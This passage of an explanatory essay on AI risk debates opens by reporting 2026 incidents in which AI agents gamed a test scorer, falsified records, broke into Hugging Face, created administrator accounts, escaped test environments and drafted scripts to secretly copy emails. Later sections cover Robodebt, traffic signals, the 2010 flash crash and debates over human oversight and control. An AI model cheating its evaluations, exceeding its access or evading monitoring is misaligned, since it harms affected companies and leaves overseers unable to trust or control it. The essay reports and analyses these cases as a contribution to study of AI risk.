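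The agents recognised in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR thought they joined in because it seemed useful for the group's cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some took on experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. This fits poorly with the idea that a system protects itself to protect its goal, although a group could pursue a shared goal in the same way.

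The incident gives stronger support to the first part of the misaligned-goals argument. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that the training had rewarded cheating. One agent was told to recreate a hidden program, but copied it instead and earned full credit. Such behaviour became more common as training went on. In the test, agents were more likely to join the others the longer they worked on a problem, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares would expect persistence to produce.

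As far as anyone can tell, the agents were not plotting against their developers. About 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained small falsifications, but the agents' stated aim was to mislead the scorer, and they described the deception openly in their reasoning. METR had limited means of checking this. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed its questions with METR beforehand and could remove confidential material. The investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand very long records, so they had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. METR could not rule out that these agents had misled it.

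### How people stopped the agents

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and they advised that it could continue. On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline but resumed the tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

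The attack ended without OpenAI's help. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Three days later an alert about activity inside OpenAI prompted another investigation, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

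OpenAI then stopped the tests, shut down the agents' message board, deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model, and on 29 July it shut down one last related version.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the paper by Bengio and colleagues, calls this a significant loss of control. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes him as saying that agents took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. OpenAI's report describes a narrower but still serious incident, in which agents gained administrator access to parts of its research systems. The article also gives a United Nations scientific panel's definition of loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous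 system. The word "reliably" makes the definition fit July's events quite well, since the agents' isolation failed and OpenAI did not know for over a week what they were doing. But once OpenAI tried to stop them, it succeeded with ordinary methods. People did not lose control permanently, and nothing in either report suggests that they came close to it.

### Other incidents in 2026

Other AI companies have the same problem as OpenAI. The Decoder reported in the summer that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. In August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) covered unauthorised actions by agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported that by September Anthropic had found a fourth case of its models entering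 outside systems without permission.

On 16 October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) described cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI classed two of them as critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them. On 18 November, OpenAI reported that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that the behaviour came from safety training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

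California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing but had made only 27 cases public. No court has tested the claims, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that OpenAI accused the state of singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

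The complaint alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, far sooner than in July, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. The delay mattered little in this case, but it could matter a great deal with a system able to copy itself elsewhere.

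The number of security incidents is a poor guide to how fast the danger is growing. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents. That count can rise because agents misbehave more, because companies run more of them, or because people have started looking. People can also suspect AI when the evidence doesn't support it. When computer failures hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase in November, the American homeland security secretary passed on a contact's theory that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to a network-capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug.

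### Is superintelligence just speculation?

Critics have long said that this argument concerns machines nobody knows how to build. Andrew Ng, then a vice president at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said in 2015 that worrying about this danger was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2018 that natural selection gave people a desire for dominance that an intelligent machine need not share. He also expected a culture of engineering safety to prevent such accidents.

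Bostrom's argument never relied on an urge to dominate, so Pinker's first point does not answer it. The agents at OpenAI showed no sign of such an urge. They broke into Hugging Face because they thought access would help them pass a test. Pinker's point about engineering has better support, though the record is mixed. OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after an alert, but the company found in early experiments that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in the same test.

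Ng's comparison looks weaker than it did in 2015, since AI agents now break into real companies. But these agents may still be very far from superintelligence. The July agents misunderstood how they were being scored, and even working together they never found a general way to fool the scorer. Their success against one company doesn't show that a later system could defeat every government trying to stop it.

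Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody knows how AI will develop, but argue that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. On its own, this reasoning would justify preparing for any catastrophe that someone could describe, so it also requires some evidence that the danger is more than a remote possibility. The incidents of 2026 provide a little evidence that training produces unintended goals, and much less that people would be unable to correct them.

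Their more practical answer is rules that take effect only when AI systems gain particular abilities. If superintelligence never comes, the strictest rules would never apply. Developers would have to show that their systems were safe. This is easier when a system can do very little, so the maker of a signal controller would have to prove almost nothing.

Such rules depend on measuring abilities before they become dangerous. Bengio and colleagues warn that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that a system lacks one. Testing also carries a risk. When OpenAI was running ExploitGym, it had turned off some of its models' safeguards to measure accurately how dangerous they were.

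## The view that present harms should come first

A third group of writers starts with what automated systems have already done to people, whereas both fears of losing control concern what AI might do later. In Scientific American in 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender listed wrongful arrests, wage theft by software that manages workers, and routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They called problems like these, rather than human extinction, the real threat of AI.

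Writers in this group usually add that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from existing harms. Each claim needs its own evidence, because someone could agree that AI is hurting people now and still doubt that talk of extinction has this effect.

### What the critics argued in 2023

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied three days later in a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify machine-made media, but said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, mass data theft and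 the concentration of power.

Their deeper objection was that the letter's warning of "powerful digital minds" hid the people who build and sell the systems. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants facing automated border controls.

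In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, likewise urged people to recognise science fiction "dressed up as science". In June, the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

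The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price answered the editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He takes commercial aviation, with roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that could wipe them out. In a world of eight billion people, a one-in-10-million chance of extinction means 800 expected deaths, so his limit is strict but not absurd. He concludes that anyone who dismisses the danger needs far stronger evidence than anyone who raises it, and that *Nature* did not have it.

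This is a good answer to people who want to stop discussing catastrophe altogether, but it does not settle how to divide a budget, because a danger can deserve serious study but not most of the money.

### Where they stand now

The critics of 2023 have moved in different directions. Mitchell now writes about humans losing control of AI. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank AI agents by how much they decide. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model decides which function to run, then how to run it and when to stop. At the top level, the system writes and runs new code and is in control. They argue that the risk to people grows with each level, and that a system free to write any code could override human control.

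They based this on earlier research and product descriptions, and did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. All four worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the following year.

In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a May 2026 episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) kept to their position and mocked a panel on extinction hosted by the American senator Bernie Sanders. Bender said of superintelligence, "I think it's never gonna happen." She described AI agents as text generators that people have connected to other software, with random actions as the result. That description fits poorly with the attack on Hugging Face two months later, when hundreds of agents worked together on a problem they had identified. Hanna's complaint that talk of autonomous AI displaces accountability is more convincing, because OpenAI's staff had switched off safeguards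 and let the tests continue after an alert.

AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, takes a position between these. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say the group takes long-term risks seriously, but they object to comparing risks by multiplying the chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live. Bender mocks one estimate of that number, 10^58. With that many future people, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 10^46 lives, which would outweigh any harm to people alive today. Müller and Spielkamp argue that such calculations present guesses as measurements and leave no room for rights. Part of this criticism does not apply to Price's argument, which counts only the eight billion people alive now. But his argument still depends on a probability, and he accepts that any figure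 would be rough and disputed.

### How Robodebt created debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed many people with very simple software. From 2015 to 2019, the government used the software to reclaim what it said were welfare overpayments. The scheme covered payments from as far back as 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator.

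People on benefits reported their income every fortnight, while their tax returns gave only a yearly total. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* explains that the system compared the two and issued a debt notice if the comparison suggested an overpayment. To compare them, it spread the annual income evenly over the year, a method called income averaging.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting that she is earning nothing. The system averages her A$26,000 annual income over all 26 fortnights, so it treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she was out of work. For simplicity, assume the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. With an income of A$1,000 she would be entitled to only A$100, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$450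 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, although she owes nothing.

The method works for someone who earns the same amount all year but fails for people who move in and out of work, who are the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. Averaging could identify cases worth checking, but it could not prove a debt. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme called the idea that averaging could prove a debt "unsound in the first place", in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia.

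### The checks that disappeared

Before Robodebt, staff had treated a mismatch as a reason to look further. They reviewed about 20,000 such files each year, according to Self-Employed Australia's extracts from the report. By the end of 2016, the scheme was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. At the old rate, staff would have needed about a year to check the cases from one week's notices.

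The government had removed the step in which a compliance officer investigated a case and contacted the person. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that the online phase had "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them.

Recipients had to do much of the checking themselves, finding payslips and bank statements, sometimes years old, to show that they did not owe the money. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says this effectively reversed the burden of proof. The letters did not explain how a debt had arisen, and during some periods they gave no contact number. So many people asked for help that the department had to hire short-term staff, who lacked the knowledge to help them.

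Estimates of how many people Robodebt harmed differ, partly because they count different things. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. According to The New Daily (2023), the government actually took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, roughly A$2,000 each. A later government put the number of victims above 500,000. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

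### How the scheme ended

Individual appeals did not stop Robodebt. Community Legal Centres Australia points out that a tribunal rejected income averaging in many cases, but each ruling applied to only one person's debt and the department kept using the method. Public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, but the scheme lasted until November 2019, when the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaged income alone. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year. In 2020 the government settled a class action, which The New Daily valued at A$1.2 billion, and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging.

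Commissioner Catherine Holmes delivered her report in July 2023, after 303 hours of hearings. She called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal. A sealed chapter recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who points out that Robodebt was not technically an AI system. It followed fixed rules, so it would rank at or below the bottom of Mitchell's scale of autonomy. A system can therefore do great damage with almost no autonomy. Robodebt also remained under human control, since ministers and officials could have switched it off on any day in those four years. The recipients lost control, because they could neither see how the system had reached its answer nor get it to stop. This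 supports DAIR's argument about responsibility much better than theories in which humanity as a whole hands power to machines.

Australia has been slow to change its law. The Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them, and iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government agreed to consider both. In April 2026 an opinion article in The New Daily complained that nothing had changed. It described newer automated assessments of vulnerable people in which a reviewer can only order another assessment, and the system then decides again. The welfare lawyer Terry Carney is less bleak in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, finding that reforms have improved protection for individuals but have done little about the deeper reasons why such schemes arise.

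### A debt letter and a red light

A faulty traffic signal is much easier to notice than a miscalculated debt. Everyone at the junction can see the light, and drivers who wait three minutes at an empty crossroads know that something is wrong. A debt letter arrives in private, and its recipient may assume that she made a mistake years ago. Hundreds of thousands of people could receive letters with the same error without knowing that others were affected.

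Appeals matter less at a junction than they did under Robodebt. Nobody can appeal against a red light, but the next green usually comes within a minute or two, and a complaint to the road agency can get the timing changed for everyone. Robodebt's victims had a formal right of appeal, but a successful appeal did not change how debts were calculated for everyone else.

Total harm can be a misleading measure here. Suppose a badly timed signal adds 20 seconds to the journeys of 20,000 people a day. Together they lose about 111 hours each day, or more than 40,000 hours a year, yet few would remember the delay by the evening. By contrast, a demand for A$2,000 can leave someone on benefits unable to pay the rent. Adding up seconds also ignores the question of whose waiting time counts.

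Errors in traffic signals can kill people as well as waste their time. The conflict monitor guards against the worst of these errors, but Robodebt had no equivalent. An equally simple rule that rejected any debt based only on averaged income would have stopped the unlawful notices before they went out.

### Tampering with signals

Another present danger is that outsiders can interfere with networked signals. In 2014 Branden Ghena and four colleagues at the University of Michigan published *Green Lights Forever*, a security study of a working network of nearly 100 signals, carried out with the cooperation of a Michigan road agency. They found that the radio links between junctions were unencrypted, equipment still used default passwords, and the controllers had a known software weakness. They showed that an intruder could take control of the lights.

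The conflict monitor prevented an intruder from creating conflicting greens, though he could still change the timing or give himself a run of greens. Ghena's team pointed out that an attacker could also exploit the monitor. Once he had tripped it, the junction would flash red until a technician visited the cabinet, so he could disable junctions faster than staff could restore them. This would cause congestion, which is serious for an ambulance, and some added risk of crashes, but nothing close to mass deaths.

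In April 2025, intruders replaced the recorded messages on pedestrian crossing buttons in several Californian cities with imitations of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The prank didn't stop the lights from working, but blind people depend on those messages to know when to cross. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 presumably had to get past more than a default password, so a road agency with weak security can no longer count on attackers being few or unskilled. Encryption and new passwords would help against both human and AI attackers.

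### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

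Some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely these harms were within ten years and how much they would matter.

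The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. "Significant" means that a result remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | not asked | +0.25, significant |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | not asked | +0.12, not significant |
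| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe but did not reliably make them less worried about present harms. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophic ones, and more likely to cause them. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms was the 0.42 fall in the second study, which the larger third study did not reproduce.

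*Nature* and DAIR made a broader claim than this experiment could test. Participants answered questions soon after reading five headlines, which is very different from seeing years of news coverage. They could also rate several dangers as equally worrying, whereas newspapers have limited space and ministers have limited time. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

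### Money and legislative time

Critics have some evidence that fear of catastrophe attracts resources. Müller and Spielkamp cite US$336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, directed to AI safety research. They also describe how its fellowship programme placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the US Senate's forums on AI. These facts are evidence of influence, but to establish distraction, critics would also need to show that the money or time would otherwise have gone to present harms. A donor who fears extinction might have spent the same money on pandemics.

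Each side thinks the other is getting the attention. Bender complains that one of the nine Senate forums dealt entirely with catastrophic risk, though the other eight did not. Sanders, speaking at the panel Bender was mocking, said there had been no serious discussion of catastrophic risk in the Senate at all.

Robodebt is a difficult case for the distraction claim. The scheme ran for four years and ended well before the open letters of 2023, so officials did not need talk of superintelligence to ignore the people they were harming. Weak appeals, political commitment to the scheme and a lack of interest in its legality were enough. The claim may still be true of particular grants or bills, but it remains unproven in general.

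### Working on both

Some writers think the quarrel is unnecessary. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, argued for connecting the two sets of concerns. Their reason, which Price quotes, is that later choices about technology "might be heavily constrained by decisions made now". For example, if a country gives people a right to human review of automated decisions, it will have to keep staff who can understand and reverse those decisions. These staff would still be useful if the systems later became much more capable, whereas a country that gets used to letting the machine review its own decisions will have nobody ready to do this work.

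In 2023, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher made a related case for judging how serious a risk is separately from the politics of who gains by stressing it. They warned that a divided field might end up managing neither kind of risk. Price draws on their work to argue that limited budgets are a reason to cooperate, because separate camps may waste effort. There were early signs of agreement. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports that a policy group including Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, called for urgent attention to both present harms and uncertain future ones.

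Müller and Spielkamp doubt that this can work while one side's method gives extinction overwhelming weight. If they are right, the two camps differ over values, and more evidence will not bring them together. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives more reason for hope. The study used several language models to break down arguments made by guests on a popular technology podcast. On extinction, optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about what AI will be able to do and whether people could recover from a failure, questions that evidence might eventually settle. But the study compared people who fear catastrophe with people who do not. It did not treat as a separate group those who put present harms first, whose objections are often about rights and power.

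Even campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure for regulation.

The two programmes overlap only partly. Auditors need access to a system's rules and records whether they are checking a welfare system or advanced AI. But a test that catches a wrongly calculated debt will not catch an agent that is hiding its actions, and limiting the training of superintelligence would not help someone charged with a false debt. Governments could first fund what both programmes need, such as access for auditors, records of incidents and the power to suspend a system, but they would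 still have to choose how to spend the rest of the money.

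## The view that this is ordinary automation

The officials who ran Robodebt used a simple tool badly. A fourth group of writers expects most of the harm from AI to come in much the same way, from people and organisations using it for their own ends. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

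"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. The paper predicts that AI will bring serious problems, including inequality, surveillance and concentrated power. But it argues that AI's effects will take decades to arrive, and that people can stay in control using methods they mostly have already. It describes this as the middle of the range of possible outcomes and gives no probability for it. It also leaves out military AI, where competitive pressure to hand over decisions may be hardest to resist.

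### Why adoption lags behind invention

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three things that people often group together as progress in AI. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when people and firms use the products, and it may require new training, new laws and differently organised workplaces. A laboratory can speed up invention without speeding up adoption much.

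Their main example is electricity. Factory owners who only replaced steam with electric power gained little. The large gains came nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners first had to redesign their factories around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed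 antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been predicting what doctors already knew.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition always rewards recklessness. Among companies developing self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. These are only three companies, in an industry where crashes are visible and easy to trace to a company. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that social media went differently, because harm was hard to trace to a product and regulators acted slowly.

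### Governing a system without approving each decision

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that as machines take over tasks, more human work will consist of specifying what the machines should do and supervising them. Traffic signals were an early example. Constables once operated them by turning a crank, and engineers now write timing plans and check how they perform.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a range of approaches to supervising AI, from having a person approve every action to trusting the AI's own training to keep it safe. Most of the useful methods lie between these extremes, and traffic signals already use several.

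| Form of control | What it does | At a traffic signal |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Restrict what the machine may do | A maximum green |
| Monitoring | Lets people step in when something looks wrong | An operator orders another plan after a crash |
| Fail-safe | Puts a faulty machine into a safe state | Flashing red |
| Auditing | Checks whether the machine meets its goals | An engineer measures how long pedestrians wait |
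| Policy | Changes the goals | A council sets a longest acceptable wait |

Nobody approves each green light, but a resident who waits two minutes to cross can complain, an engineer can retime the junction, and a council can tell its engineers to stop favouring drivers. They all act far more slowly than the controller, though this matters less because a bad timing plan repeats the same mistake all day, so one correction fixes thousands of green lights.

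Requiring a person to approve every green would make the signals worse. A junction with two greens in each 60-second cycle would need 2,880 approvals a day, so a city with 1,000 junctions would need nearly 2.9 million. If each approval took two seconds, with every light red in the meantime, it would add 4 seconds of lost time to each cycle in the earlier worked example and lengthen the best cycle from 57 seconds to 77. The city would also need about as many people as it would to have police officers direct traffic again.

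Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose a controller makes one bad decision in 100,000. A reviewer catches nine out of ten bad decisions but wrongly blocks one good decision in 1,000. In a million decisions, the reviewer stops 9 bad ones and about 1,000 good ones. Review is then worthwhile only if preventing one bad decision matters more than avoiding about 110 needless interruptions. If one decision in ten were bad, the same reviewer would stop 90,000 bad decisions and only 900 good ones. Individual review therefore makes much more sense for crude debt calculations than for green lights.

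Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people who must approve everything will either start approving without checking or lose out to a faster, less safe competitor. But their alternative relies on somebody acting on what the monitoring, audits and complaints reveal, which the officials running Robodebt failed to do for four years.

### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets are a harder test than traffic signals, because trading programs react to one another within fractions of a second. On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling amid worries about Greece's debts. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were together worth about $4.1 billion. The seller was Waddell & Reed Financial, a Kansas firm, according to Mother Jones (2010).

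The trader could have managed the sale personally but chose an algorithm, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The algorithm sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes.

The rule assumed that heavy trading meant the market could absorb more sales. But high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very quickly, were trading many of the contracts among themselves. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 1,800 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pushed the volume up to 100,000, it would sell 9,000, even though no additional investors wanted to keep the contracts.

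That September, staff of the two federal market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reported in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* that the sale had hit a nervous market and that many traders then withdrew. As Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* explains, so few willing buyers and sellers remained that some securities traded at absurd prices. The main share indexes, already down about 4 per cent, fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, and a few shares sold for a cent. Most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m., roughly half an hour after the sale began.

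An automatic safeguard helped to end the fall. At 2:45 p.m. the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, without anyone having to notice the problem and order the pause. The price began to recover soon afterwards.

Market-wide trading halts already existed, but prices had not fallen far enough to trigger them. In June 2010 the SEC approved trial halts for individual shares, which stopped trading for five minutes if a price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. From 2013 a system called limit up–limit down replaced these single-share halts. It blocks trades outside a price band that moves with the market, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. Regulators also lowered the first threshold for a market-wide halt to a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500. Market-wide halts stopped trading four times in March 2020.

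### A warning or a successful repair?

In *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, Eisenpress (2024) cites the crash as an early example of the danger of handing control to algorithms. He points out that nobody on Wall Street wanted the crash and argues that the algorithms "simply moved too fast for human oversight". He expects competition to force companies to appoint AI managers and political parties to rely on AI strategists in the same way.

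This reading explains how the crash started. Programs that each did roughly what their owners had asked produced a result none of the owners wanted, before people could work out what was happening. But the crash also began with an ordinary human mistake. Somebody chose a selling rule with no minimum price, which is a little like running an actuated signal with no maximum green. Eisenpress says algorithms wiped a trillion dollars off the market, but most of that value was back the same afternoon.

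Narayanan and Kapoor use the flash crash as an example of regulators responding to a new danger with new curbs, including circuit breakers. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said the official findings confirmed the importance of steps taken since May, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Schapiro, Kanjorski Comment on Flash Crash Report* (2010). Narayanan and Kapoor's reading explains the recovery and the reforms. It also fits their wider argument about control, because a person approving each trade could not have kept up the way a limit set in advance could.

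Fixing the problem was harder than this suggests. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash. The 2010 findings had not named him. On 24 August 2015, the newer safeguards halted trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made some funds harder to price. Regulators had to keep adjusting the rules.

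They could do so because markets are unusually easy to pause. Shares can stop trading for five minutes with little harm, and the exchanges could cancel the most extreme trades afterwards. The SEC could impose the same halts on every American exchange, so none lost business by complying. A government that had let AI run its ministries could not cancel a year of decisions, and no regulator could make rival countries pause together. The crash is good evidence that institutions can repair a short, visible and largely reversible failure, but much weaker evidence about how they would handle the slow changes that Eisenpress goes on to describe.

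### If AI can do the supervising

The political scientist Yascha Mounk raised the chief objection in a 2026 interview with Narayanan, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. People may keep the work of choosing problems and checking results only because AI cannot yet do it well. Mounk asked what would stop AI agents from taking over that work within three, five or ten years, perhaps in new companies designed around them. Narayanan called this a key point of disagreement with his critics.

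His answer starts from a model of mental work that he and Kapoor call a "decide, execute, deliver" sandwich. In software engineering, roughly a third of the work is deciding what to build, a third is writing and fixing the code, and a third is checking, integrating, maintaining and taking responsibility for the result. AI is shrinking the middle third. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), they argue that better AI alone will not overcome the obstacles to automating the other two.

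With these proportions, making coding ten times faster raises an engineer's output by only about 43 per cent, because the other two thirds of the work takes as long as before. If AI also halved the time spent deciding and delivering, output would rise to about 2.7 times its original level. The model therefore explains why fast coding has not made engineers redundant, but its forecast depends on the point Mounk questioned.

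Narayanan gave a fuller answer that July in a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He compared the change to moving from a rowing boat to a large ship, where engines do the heavy work and many people have jobs steering. As evidence that supervision is still needed, he reported that over about two years the accuracy of leading AI models had risen sharply, while their reliability had risen by only 5 or 10 percentage points. A business can safely automate work with an agent that always succeeds at the same 70 per cent of tasks, but not with one that has the same success rate and might fail unpredictably at any task.

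He argued that, for now, an agent can have any two of three properties, but not all three: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without people. A signal controller can run without people where the stakes are high because it does only one job. A general-purpose AI running a city's traffic centre would need all three properties.

Reliability could improve, though, and Narayanan hopes it will. He says a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be "already dystopian", whether or not the AI was aligned. He thinks people should refuse to build it, and he expects this to take hard political work. That is a claim about what people should do, whereas the 2025 essay predicted that market forces would do most to keep people in control, because badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using. If AI supervisors became reliable,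 that commercial reason would disappear and the argument would depend on political opposition.

Here Narayanan comes close to the people who fear a gradual loss of control. He told his audience that handing tasks to agents without understanding how they work would lead people to "gradually give up control over time", and that relying on AI for unfamiliar tasks makes people lose what skill they have. He differs from Kulveit and colleagues mainly in thinking that people have decades to prevent this. He also limits his thesis, saying it holds "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, for example if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

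### How slow was adoption in 2026?

Software engineering is the hardest case for the slow-adoption claim, because AI has spread faster there than in almost any other profession. Narayanan told Mounk that AI was already writing most code about three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. The number of software engineers was still growing, though perhaps a little more slowly than before. The wider economy had not changed much either. Kapoor and Narayanan report in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, accepts that American growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent.

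These figures count against predictions of sudden mass unemployment, but they come largely from people defending the theory, and one of the supporting examples is doubtful. The keynote describes employment among translators as more or less stable, while the 2025 essay had named translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses.

Employment is also a poor measure of how much people delegate. Within a few years, AI took over most of the writing of code, and with it many small choices about how programs work, but few engineers lost their jobs. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes another rapid shift, the move of AI agents into daily use during 2026, and points out that a user who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue it. A cautious road agency could spend decades deciding whether to let AI time its signals and meanwhile buy ordinary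 controllers whose software AI had largely written.

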